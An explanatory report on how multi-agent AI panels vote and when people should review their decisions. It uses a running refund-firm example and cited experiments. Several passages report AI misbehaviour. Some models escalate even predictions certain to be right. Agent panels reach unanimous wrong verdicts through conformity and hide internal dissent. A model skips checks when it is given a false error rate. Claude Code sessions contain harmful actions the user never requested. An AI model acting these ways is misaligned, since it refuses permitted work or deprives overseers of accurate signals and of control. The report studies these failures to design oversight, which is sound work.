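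Literature screening shows the trade with real cases. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, ran pairs of models over 119,695 records from the searches behind 23 medical reviews. The original reviewers had included 271 of these. The researchers measured *recall*, the share of those 271 that a rule keeps, and *precision*, the share of the kept records that belong among them. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results were:

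| Rule for keeping a record | Recall | Relevant papers lost | Precision | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model wants it | 93.7% | 17 | 3.7% | about 6,800 |
| Both models want it | 79.0% | 57 | 11.2% | about 1,900 |

The looser rule saves 40 relevant papers but leaves people about 4,900 more records to read, or roughly 120 for each paper saved. A review team may well accept that, since losing a relevant paper is the worse mistake. Both models are old, but newer ones do not remove the problem. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, 2026) compared eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with seven older ones and found that the average correlation between the models' decisions and the correct ones rose only from 0.347 to 0.365.

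When no cases go to a person, the number of votes needed to approve determines the number needed to refuse. If k of n votes are enough to approve, then n − k + 1 votes are enough to refuse. For example, if two models screen papers and one vote is enough to keep a paper, both must vote against it to exclude it. A firm that can refer cases to a person can set separate thresholds for approving and refusing, and refer every case that meets neither.

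Requiring more votes to refuse a refund than to approve one can cut the firm's reviews by a third. Suppose that 1,000 of its 1,500 four-to-one claims have a majority for approval, which is wrong in 60 cases, and the other 500 have a majority for refusal, which is wrong in 90. If the firm approved on four votes but refused only on five, it would accept 8,000 decisions, of which 200 would be wrong (140 unanimous and 60 four-to-one). That is 2.5%, which still meets the firm's limit. It would refer 2,000 claims for review, down from 3,000 when both answers needed five votes.

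The two answers may need different levels of agreement even if the two mistakes are equally serious, because the same number of votes can be more reliable for one answer than for the other. Hilkenmeier and colleagues, for example, found that unanimous "relevant" labels were far less reliable than unanimous "irrelevant" ones.

### Vetoes and irreversible actions

If agents approve too readily, a majority vote will too. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four models veto an item raised that to 30.9%, still less than a third, while the panel accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed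 feedback already labeled valid or invalid to find that four was the best number.

A rule that lets four judges reject looks the same as one that requires 11 approvals, but about 10% of the judges' votes were missing at first. A missing vote counts as an approval under the first rule and as a rejection under the second. The first rule worked better for Jain and colleagues because little of the feedback was invalid. A firm about to pay out money might prefer the second.

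A veto can also belong to one particular agent. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a design for controlling changes that AI systems make to computer infrastructure. The design rejects a change if a veto-holder or enough other agents object, approves it if enough agents approve, and otherwise escalates it. Riskier changes need more approvals. The proposal does not test whether such vetoes prevent errors.

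A veto can make sense when the agent holding it is more accurate than the others. If the three independent agents from before need two approvals and one agent has a veto, the rule passes 1.9% of bad claims instead of 2.8%, but refers 10.9% of good ones instead of 2.8%. That is a poor trade if the veto-holder is no better than the others. But if access to a fraud database means it misses only 1% of bad claims and wrongly flags only 2% of good ones, the rule passes 0.2% of bad claims and refers 3.0% of good ones.

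In *Why consensus is not verification*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Engelland (2026) writes that code-review tools use majority votes for routine decisions and unanimity for irreversible ones, but names no tool and gives no error rates. Li and Hai's proof supports requiring more agreement for irreversible decisions, since a mistake there usually does more harm, but it does not show that unanimity is safe enough. In the three-agent example, a panel that requires unanimity still approves 1.1% of bad claims, and for some irreversible actions a firm may want a person to decide however the agents vote.

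### Sealed votes or discussion first

In a *sealed vote*, each agent answers before it sees any other agent's answer. In *multi-agent debate*, the agents answer, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes for several rounds. A vote on the final answers then usually decides the outcome.

Discussion has added little to the accuracy of a sealed majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two on seven tests, using five copies of a small model. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, while five copies averaged 76.9% with a sealed vote and 73.8% with the best form of discussion. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

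Choi and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of giving the right answer. On average, 60% of the answers an agent receives are then right. If the agent moves towards each answer in proportion to the number of agents that gave it, its expected chance of being right stays at 60%, although individual agents' chances rise or fall. This assumes that agents find right and wrong answers equally persuasive. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this explanation with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate converges on the truth if it starts from a correct answer. An organisation deciding a live case cannot know whether its debate starts from one.

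The way a discussion ends also matters. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had three copies of Llama 3 8B discuss questions while playing different experts. Under the voting protocols, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted. Under the consensus protocols, they talked until enough of them agreed on one answer. The scores below are averages, with a single agent reasoning step by step for comparison:

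| Test | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher than voting on the three knowledge tests, but voting scored 13.2 points higher on the three reasoning tests. Almost all of voting's advantage came from reading comprehension and murder mysteries. Within the consensus protocols, requiring all three agents to agree instead of a majority changed the score by no more than 2.3 points on any test. On the multi-step questions, having each agent write its first draft independently raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while longer discussions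 slightly lowered it. Both kinds of protocol involved discussion, so the comparison doesn't directly test sealed votes.

A later study, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), separated the effect of seeing other agents' answers from the effect of thinking again. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. Their majority vote, taken before they saw each other's answers, was right on 76.2%. Each agent then reconsidered the questions that had split the panel, either alone or after reading the others' answers and reasoning. Both methods raised the panel's accuracy to 77.35%, but discussion used 57% more text than reconsidering alone. Discussion corrected 107 panel answers that were wrong after solitary reconsideration and spoiled 107 that were right.

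Of the agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer when they saw the other agents' answers without reasons. The switch was from wrong to right in 349 cases, from right to wrong in 295, and from one wrong answer to another in 316.

The main danger for an acceptance rule is that discussion produces agreement faster than it corrects errors. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether computer programs were correct, first in a sealed vote and then over three rounds of discussion. On the 291 programs with usable answers in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. By the third round, unanimous wrong verdicts had risen from 8 to 22, and every wrong verdict was unanimous.

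Under a unanimity rule, a person would have reviewed 176 of these programs after the sealed vote, including 16 that the majority had judged wrongly. After three rounds, a person would have reviewed only two, both of which the majority had judged correctly. The disagreement lost over those rounds was a weak sign of error, since the sealed majority was wrong on 9% of the split verdicts and 7% of the unanimous ones. But these 291 programs were easier than average, because Shu had to drop programs when a judge's answer was unreadable, which happened more often on contested ones. A close vote was a stronger sign of error in the sealed vote on all 600 programs, where the majority was right on 65% of the four-to-three splits and 85.5% of the rest.

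Persuasion explains little of the convergence. Shu found that asking the judges to take a second look, without showing them any other verdicts, produced 80% of the rise in unanimity. Showing them the real verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of the rise. When the judges saw made-up verdicts assigned at random, 89.5% of those that changed their answer moved towards the made-up majority.

A changed vote may also hide a remaining conflict inside the model. Ni (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, confronted agents with scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. In all four models tested, agents that adopted the wrong answer still had internal traces of the intermediate fact behind their original one. An organisation that keeps only the final votes could not see this. It also could not always tell whether agents had copied one another or shared an error. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization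 Improvement*, showed this with a model of two reviewers whose public records look the same in both cases.

Discussion is more useful when agents have to produce a list than when they choose between two answers. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested panels that looked for faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. Majority voting found only 38% to 63% of the faults, because the judges seldom marked exactly the same step. Pooling every step that any judge marked gave most of the benefit of having several judges, and discussion beat pooling in four of six panels.

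A firm that wants both can take a sealed vote first, apply its acceptance rule to the result, and let the agents discuss only the claims already going to human review. The discussion may then give the reviewer useful arguments without turning a split vote into an accepted decision.

### Comparing a panel with one agent

A panel is usually more accurate than one agent of the same quality, but sometimes only slightly. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, five copies of GPT-4o were 1.1 points more accurate than one and used five times as much text. Using a better model may improve accuracy for less money. In the Colombian law test, the best model alone was more accurate than the majority vote of all 15.

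Several agents can also divide the work instead of voting on it. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, tested this in October 2026 on 300 computer-generated credit memos, the documents in which a lender explains a decision. A reviewer had to check each memo against six requirements, such as whether every statement of the applicant's income matched. One agent checked all six, or a team of three agents on the same model checked two each. Because Liu knew where the defects were, the experiment could count missed defects and false alarms separately. Liu also ran the single agent three times, which is closer to the voting panels above. Each cell gives the share of defects caught, then the share of sound items wrongly flagged:

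| Model | One agent | Team of three | Three runs, at least two flag | Three runs, any flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3%, 16.0% | 73.3%, 25.4% | 58.9%, 14.0% | 85.4%, 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2%, 4.7% | 83.4%, 7.6% | 84.0%, 4.8% | 95.6%, 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5%, 1.3% | 87.7%, 2.5% | 84.3%, 0.3% | 92.9%, 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4%, 0.0% | 99.1%, 1.3% | 99.7%, 0.0% | 100%, 0.1% |

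On three models, the team caught more defects than the single agent but also raised more false alarms. On Sonnet 5.5, the strongest model, it caught two fewer defects and raised 15 more false alarms. Most of those 15 came from an agent objecting to a sentence that belonged to a requirement it had not been shown. When Liu showed each agent the full list of requirements, the Sonnet team's false alarm rate fell from 1.3% to 0.3%.

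Whether the team pays depends on the cost of a missed defect compared with a false alarm. If a share p of the checks involve a defect, the team's errors cost less than the single agent's when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (extra false-alarm rate / extra share of defects caught) × (1 − p) / p.

For Haiku 5.5, the first fraction on the right is 0.22. If 2% of checks involve a defect, there are 49 sound items for each defective one, so a miss must be about 0.22 × 49 = 11 times as bad as a false alarm for the team to be worth using. The ratio is 34 for Qwen3.5 27B and 38 for Qwen3.5 9B. Sonnet 5.5 has no such ratio because the team caught fewer defects. These figures leave out the cost of running the team, which used 2.2 to 2.4 times as much text. They are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 10 to 134 for Qwen3.5 27B.

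Running the single agent three times was a better use of extra computation than running the team. With defects in 2% of checks, requiring two flags out of three gave the lowest weighted error as long as a miss counted as less than roughly 15 to 55 false alarms, depending on the model. Above that, acting on any flag was best. The team did not have the lowest weighted error at any ratio Liu tried.

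The repeated runs still shared many errors. One run of Haiku 5.5 missed 17.5% of defects. If errors had been independent across runs, about 0.5% of defects would have escaped all three runs, but 7.1% did.

The results come from short, artificial memos with defects in 37% of the checks. They also depend on Liu's instruction to the agents to decide each requirement once and not return to it. When the agents checked 100 memos without that instruction, the Qwen3.5 27B team caught almost no more defects than the single agent, and its false-alarm rate was 12 percentage points higher.

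A panel that doesn't improve accuracy can still help sort claims for review, but only if its agents disagree often enough. Three runs of Haiku 5.5 disagreed on 11% of the checks, while three runs of Sonnet 5.5 disagreed on fewer than 1%.

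## Weighing the cost of a review against the cost of an error

The refund firm can use the agents' votes to rank claims by how likely they are to be wrong. To decide whether a person should review a doubtful claim, the firm must also consider what a review costs, how often it catches a mistake, and how much harm the mistake would do.

### The break-even rule

Take one claim that the panel has decided, and let

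- e be the chance that the decision is wrong,
- d the catch rate, or the chance that a reviewer corrects the decision if it is wrong,
- L the cost of an error that nobody catches, and
- c the cost of a review.

Without a review, the expected cost of errors on this claim is eL. With a review, the firm pays c for certain and the error survives with probability e(1 − d), so the expected cost is c + e(1 − d)L. The review is the cheaper choice when c + e(1 − d)L is less than eL, which simplifies to

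e × d × L > c.

The firm should therefore review a claim when its chance of error is above c / (dL). With a $5 review, an 80% catch rate and a $200 error, the break-even point is 5 / (0.8 × 200), or 3.1%. A $5 review prevents an expected loss of $16 on a four-to-one claim, which is wrong 10% of the time, but only $3.20 on a unanimous claim, which is wrong 2% of the time.

This version assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they overturn 1% of the correct ones, and each of those errors also costs $200, the break-even point rises to 4.3%.

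### Chow's rule and its later versions

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described when a recognition system should "reject" an item, meaning give no answer. It should do so whenever the probability of its most likely answer is below a threshold, which depends on the cost of a rejection relative to an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example for yes/no questions in which a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error. The system then answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and rejects anything in between. The answer is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. Likewise, the refund firm only needs to know whether the error rate at each agreement level is above or below break-even.

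Recent work on AI agents uses the same comparison. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, assume a perfect reviewer. If q is the chance that the agent's decision is right (so q = 1 − e), the agent should act when q is above 1 − c/L and otherwise ask a person. For the refund firm, that threshold is 97.5%. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, allows for a reviewer who makes mistakes. If r is the chance that a decision is still wrong after review, a review pays when

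q < 1 − r − c/L.

If reviewers miss a share 1 − d of errors and introduce none, then r is e(1 − d), and this condition becomes the break-even rule above. But r differs between agreement levels. After review, 4% of the firm's split claims are still wrong (120 of 3,000). If people also reviewed the unanimous claims, 0.4% of those would still be wrong. Suppose an error costs $1,000 and the firm uses the 4% figure for every claim. It would then review only claims with less than a 95.5% chance of being right, which excludes the unanimous claims, at 98%. With the correct figure of 0.4% for unanimous claims, the threshold is 99.1%, so they are worth reviewing.

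A reviewer who decides each case afresh has to be more accurate than the system on the cases they review, or the reviews will lower overall accuracy. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested this with a model that predicted whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon on a given day. Their rule sent 44% of days to a simulated reviewer, and the model was already right on 93% of those days. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

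### What each policy costs the refund firm

Applied to the firm's 10,000 monthly claims, the four possible policies cost:

| Claims that people review | Cost of reviews | Errors that take effect | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 740 | $148,000 | $148,000 |
| Three-to-two splits | $7,500 | 380 | $76,000 | $83,500 |
| All splits | $15,000 | 260 | $52,000 | $67,000 |
| Every claim | $50,000 | 148 | $29,600 | $79,600 |

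Reviewing every split is cheapest. Going on to review the unanimous claims would cost another $35,000 and prevent 112 errors worth $22,400.

If the firm relied on its average error rate, it would review every claim, because 7.4% of all decisions are wrong and the break-even point is 3.1%. That would waste $12,600 a month on claims that are mostly right. Relying on the average can also lead to too little review. If an error cost only $50, the break-even point would be 12.5%, so the firm would review nothing and its errors would cost $37,000. Reviewing just the three-to-two splits, which are wrong 30% of the time, would reduce the total cost to $26,500.

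The error rate at each agreement level is an average over different kinds of claims. Suppose that 500 of the 7,000 unanimous claims involve gifts bought abroad, and that 60 of those 500 decisions are wrong. The other 6,500 have an error rate of 1.2%, which makes them even less worth reviewing. But the gift claims have an error rate of 12%, well above break-even, so reviewing them would save the firm another $7,100 a month. To find such a group, the firm has to break down its error rates by type of claim as well as by votes.

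### When reviewers run out of time

The $5 price holds only if the firm can always buy another review. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing all 3,000 split claims takes 500 hours a month, which may be more time than the firm's reviewers have.

Yu and colleagues proved that an organisation with a fixed number of reviews should use them on the cases with the largest expected saving. For the refund firm, a review saves $43 on a three-to-two claim and $11 on a four-to-one claim, after subtracting its own cost. With time for 2,000 reviews, people should check all 1,500 three-to-two claims and 500 of the four-to-one claims, for a total cost of $78,000. Each additional review would prevent $16 of expected loss, so the firm could pay reviewers up to $16 a claim for overtime. Until the firm adds reviews, checking any other claim means leaving a four-to-one claim unchecked and losing that $16.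 The other claim therefore needs an error chance above 10%, rather than 3.1%, to justify a review.

When some reviews take longer than others, the firm should rank claims by saving per minute. It can also gain a great deal by helping reviewers find mistakes quickly. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated two ways of checking applications for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In the first, a statistical model picked the applications most likely to contain an error, and a reviewer searched whole categories of each, such as earned income. Chohlas-Wood assumed that each category took ten minutes to search and that half the searches succeeded. In the second, an AI system flagged a specific discrepancy, which was assumed to take five minutes to check and to lead to a correction in 80% of real errors. Under these assumptions, the break-even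 rule justifies checking a flag at less than a third of the error chance needed to justify searching a category. In the main simulation, using the statistical model alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with AI flags. However, the times and catch rates are assumptions, and the AI system is hypothetical. A refund firm could try something similar by showing reviewers why the dissenting agent objected.

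A firm short of time might instead ask people to review more quickly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that once the work exceeds the available hours, either some cases go unreviewed or each gets a thinner review, and more errors escape either way. With 250 hours, the refund firm could give the 1,500 three-to-two claims ten minutes each and correct 360 errors. It could also give all 3,000 split claims five minutes each, but to correct more errors that way, reviewers would still have to catch more than 60% of the 600 errors in those claims.

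Reviews also delay other work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that reviews AI drafts as they arrive at random, and in which errors that escape come back later as extra work. A draft contains an error with probability π, and an escaped error costs K. Each extra minute of review removes a constant fraction, κ, of the remaining risk. A minute of the reviewer's time has a price θ, which reflects the longer wait it imposes on every other task in the queue. The first minute of review therefore prevents an expected loss of κKπ and costs θ, so a review is worth starting only if

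π > θ / (κK).

This is the break-even rule again, with the speed at which a reviewer finds errors in place of the catch rate and the price of delay in place of the $5, but here θ rises as the queue gets longer. In one calculated example, the same number of drafts arrived but more of them were risky. The longer reviews and extra corrections more than doubled the average wait, and the threshold for starting a review rose from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%.

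Reviewers in this model also stop checking a draft once its remaining risk falls to the threshold. Checking would reduce a 40% chance of error to 10.6% in the quieter setting, but only to 32.9% in the busier one. So reviewers who minimise cost check less thoroughly when more drafts are likely to be wrong. Bartolucci and Vivo derived this from assumptions about a single team, not from observing real reviewers. Still, the result suggests that a firm whose difficult claims arrive at busy times, such as after a holiday, should not base its review threshold on a quiet month.

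*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. If a reviewer's load exceeds that limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. For the refund firm, slowing down could mean paying some refunds a day late, which may cost less than letting the extra claims through unchecked.

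### Leaving the decision to the model

The firm could skip these calculations and tell each agent to ask a person when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models decide whether to ask. The models predicted recorded outcomes, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan. Most prompts included a rule of thumb and its accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

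All eight models escalated less when the stated accuracy was higher, but they differed greatly in how much accuracy they required. The estimated accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for the larger of two Qwen3.5 models and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For two others it was above 100%, which means they would usually escalate even a prediction that was certain to be right. Size did not explain the pattern, since GPT-5-nano's threshold was 38 points higher than that of the larger GPT-5-mini.

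These prompts did not mention costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself, but each suits a particular ratio of error cost to review cost. With a perfect reviewer, a 53% threshold is right if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and a 92% threshold is right if it costs about 12 times as much. The refund firm's errors cost 40 times as much as a review, so an agent with either threshold would act on far too many doubtful claims. Other experiments have found even lower thresholds. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39%.

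Stating the costs helped only some of the time. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, the right threshold was 75%. The share of choices that matched it was:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

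Training Qwen3.5 9B to write out the expected-cost calculation raised its score to nearly 100%, even on a type of decision missing from the training. But the prompt supplied the accuracy figure for the calculation. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and only 48% to 68% of its choices were right at the four-to-one cost ratio.

None of these models is current, and a newer one was good at judging when checking was worthwhile. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs that each contained nine figures. Looking up a figure counted as three minutes and letting an error through counted as ten hours, so checking all nine was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the model that the rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in just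 over half, and at 10% and above it always did.

The same model failed when Lijo told it that 3% of briefs contained an error and the real share was 30%. It made no checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

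An agent therefore needs a measured error rate even if it handles the costs perfectly, and once the firm has that rate, ordinary software can apply the threshold. The literature review in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes supporting evidence from an experiment called RiskEval. Models declined to answer about equally often whatever the stated penalty for a mistake, and applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards gave better results.

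### When the cost of an error is a guess

Few firms know what an error costs them. A wrongly refused refund might lead to a phone call, a lost customer or nothing at all, and the $200 in the running example could easily be $100 or $400. *UtilityBench* (2026) notes that common ways of scoring a model's confidence leave such costs unspecified, although turning confidence into a decision requires them.

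A firm can get around much of this uncertainty by working out the error cost at which its decision would change. At each agreement level, that cost is c / (ed), which is also what the firm pays in reviews for every error it prevents. This comes to $20.83 for three-to-two splits, $62.50 for four-to-one splits and $312.50 for unanimous claims:

| Cost of an uncaught error | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
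| Below $20.83 | Review nothing |
| $20.83 to $62.50 | Review three-to-two splits |
| $62.50 to $312.50 | Review all splits |
| Above $312.50 | Review every claim |

Managers who disagree about whether an error costs $100 or $300 can still agree on the policy. If one of them thinks it costs $1,000, the disagreement matters, because break-even falls to 0.6% and reviewing every claim costs $198,000, compared with $275,000 for reviewing only the splits.

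The catch rate matters as much as the error cost because the rule uses only their product. If reviewers catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, each boundary in the table doubles.

Underestimating the cost of an error tends to lose more money than overestimating it. If the firm assumes $200 and the true cost is $1,000, it loses $77,000 a month by leaving the unanimous claims unchecked. If it assumes $1,000 and the true cost is $200, it wastes $12,600 on unnecessary reviews. Lijo found a similar imbalance in a mathematical model of a person checking AI drafts, where typical errors took five minutes to find. A person who overestimated the AI's reliability by a factor of ten lost 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors. A person who underestimated it by the same factor lost seven minutes.

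In their river study, Yu and colleagues set the cost of a review at one unit and varied the assumed cost of missing a dangerously warm day from 1 to 500 units. Across that range, their rule sent between 1.7% and 44% of days to a reviewer. When a miss cost 5 units, the reviews cost slightly more than they saved. At 10 units, they cut total costs by 19%, and at 100 by 78%. These savings assume a perfect reviewer.

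### Expensive errors and harm to others

An average error cost can hide a few errors that cost far more than the rest. Suppose one refund claim in 100 is very large, and an uncaught error on it costs $10,100, while an error on any other claim costs $100. The average is still $200, but the break-even error rate is now 0.06% for the large claims and 6.25% for the others, so people should review every large claim even when the agents are unanimous. If large claims are spread evenly across the agreement levels, this adds 70 reviews a month. They would cost $350, prevent about one error and reduce the firm's expected costs by about $11,000.

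This works only if the firm can recognise the expensive claims in advance and knows what they cost. If it estimated the cost of an error from 50 past mistakes, there would be a 60% chance that none of them was expensive, in which case it would conclude that an error costs $100. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, gives each type of failure its own probability and cost instead of relying on a single average. Lonkar advises stating costs in money only where evidence supports the figures, and otherwise counting errors separately by severity. An organisation may set a limit on the most serious errors that applies regardless of what the reviews cost.

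When an error costs far more than a review, it is also harder to measure the error rate precisely enough to decide what to review. In the river study's main scenario, missing a warm day cost as much as 100 reviews, and a false alarm cost as much as three. The break-even risk of error was therefore 1% when the model predicted a safe day and 33% when it predicted a warm one. Yu and colleagues built a detailed risk estimator from 1,195 past predictions, and it ranked the model's errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did. Yet using the estimator to choose which predictions to review led to a higher total cost, 0.57 units a day compared with 0.42, partly because there were too few past cases to show reliably which risks were above 1%.

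The cost of one error can also depend on how many others there are. From October 2027, a US state will have to pay at least 5% of its SNAP benefit costs if its payment error rate reaches 6%. A state just above 6% could avoid a charge of hundreds of millions of dollars by correcting a few more payments, while a state already well below 6% would have no charge to avoid. A fixed value of L would therefore be misleading in both states.

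A firm that counts only its own costs may also overlook harm to other people. The SNAP error rate counts a dollar underpaid the same as a dollar overpaid, though an underpayment leaves a poor household with less money for food. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI can look cheap when customers or other departments have to deal with its mistakes, because the organisation never records that work.

Suppose that a refund error costs the firm $50 and the customer $150. If the firm counts only its own $50, it will stop reviewing claims on which the agents split four to one, since those reviews cost $7,500 a month and prevent only $6,000 of its own losses. Stopping saves the firm $1,500 a month but lets through another 120 errors, which cost customers $18,000. If the firm counts both losses, the reviews prevent $24,000 in losses a month and are clearly worthwhile.

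## How many errors human reviewers catch

The refund firm's budget is based on reviewers correcting 80% of the wrong decisions they see. In experiments, people have caught from less than 15% to more than 90% of what they were looking for, depending on the task and how often there was something to find. An organisation that treats every reviewed decision as safe may therefore badly underestimate how many mistakes take effect.

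### Corrections and false overturns

The *false-overturn rate* is the share of correct decisions sent to reviewers that they change to wrong ones. The firm's 3,000 split claims include 600 wrong decisions and 2,400 correct ones. With a catch rate of 80% and a false-overturn rate of 5%, reviewers would correct 480 errors and create 120 new ones.

False overturns do the most damage where errors are rare. The 7,000 unanimous claims contain 140 wrong decisions and 6,860 right ones. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors would correct 112, but if they also overturned 2% of the right decisions, they would create 137 new errors. The review would then cost the firm $35,000 a month and leave it with 25 more wrong decisions than it had before.

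The firm cannot work out how many errors reviewers correct, or how many right decisions they make wrong, from how often they change a decision. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 split claims were decided wrongly, and reviewers change 480 decisions. They may have corrected 480 errors and changed no right decisions, which leaves 120 wrong decisions. Or they may have corrected 360 errors and changed 120 right decisions to wrong ones, which leaves 360. The firm needs claims with known answers to tell which happened.

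### Anthropic's test of human approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In "auto mode", an automated check reads each action instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared user approval with the automated check.

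A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the vendor was recording what they approved. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no harm.

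Each of the 1,053 testers saw one dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The automated check did equally well throughout. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the early and late figures come from different people.

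People also added little to the automated check. They stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands it missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16. Using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that people may catch an unusually small share of the errors an AI system has already let through.

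The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that users could do without permission requests. The experiment compared people with a single automated check, not with a panel of agents that vote. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Approving a command in the middle of a coding task is also quicker and more distracting than deciding a refund claim. The firm's reviewers might do far better than 13.6%, but the firm has no grounds for assuming 80% until it measures how many errors they catch.

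People seem to engage more with an occasional decision about a whole task than with a stream of small decisions. In Anthropic's records of real use, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of single permission requests. These figures are not catch rates, since most commands are safe and a user may reject a harmless plan for being the wrong approach.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

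### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust automated output too much and stop forming an independent view. In an experiment that Lijo discusses, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the researchers knew the AI model handled badly. Consultants who had the model finished faster than those who worked without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

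Lijo points out that over-trust is only one explanation. People with little at stake in an experiment might reasonably decide that careful checking isn't worth their time. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the stakes or by telling people how often the model was wrong. The refund firm would need to tell reviewers the agents' error rate if they trust the agents too much, or give them a reason to care about errors if they see none.

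Fatigue also weakens review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, describes how repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. They may then disengage from the work and eventually lose the skills needed to judge it. Fatigue could explain the decline over Anthropic's sessions, but so could experience, because a person who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

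Psychologists call this second pattern the *low-prevalence effect*, meaning that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), their participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

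Later experiments found the same effect in trained professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested people who read mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, these readers missed 30% of the cancers under clinical conditions, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

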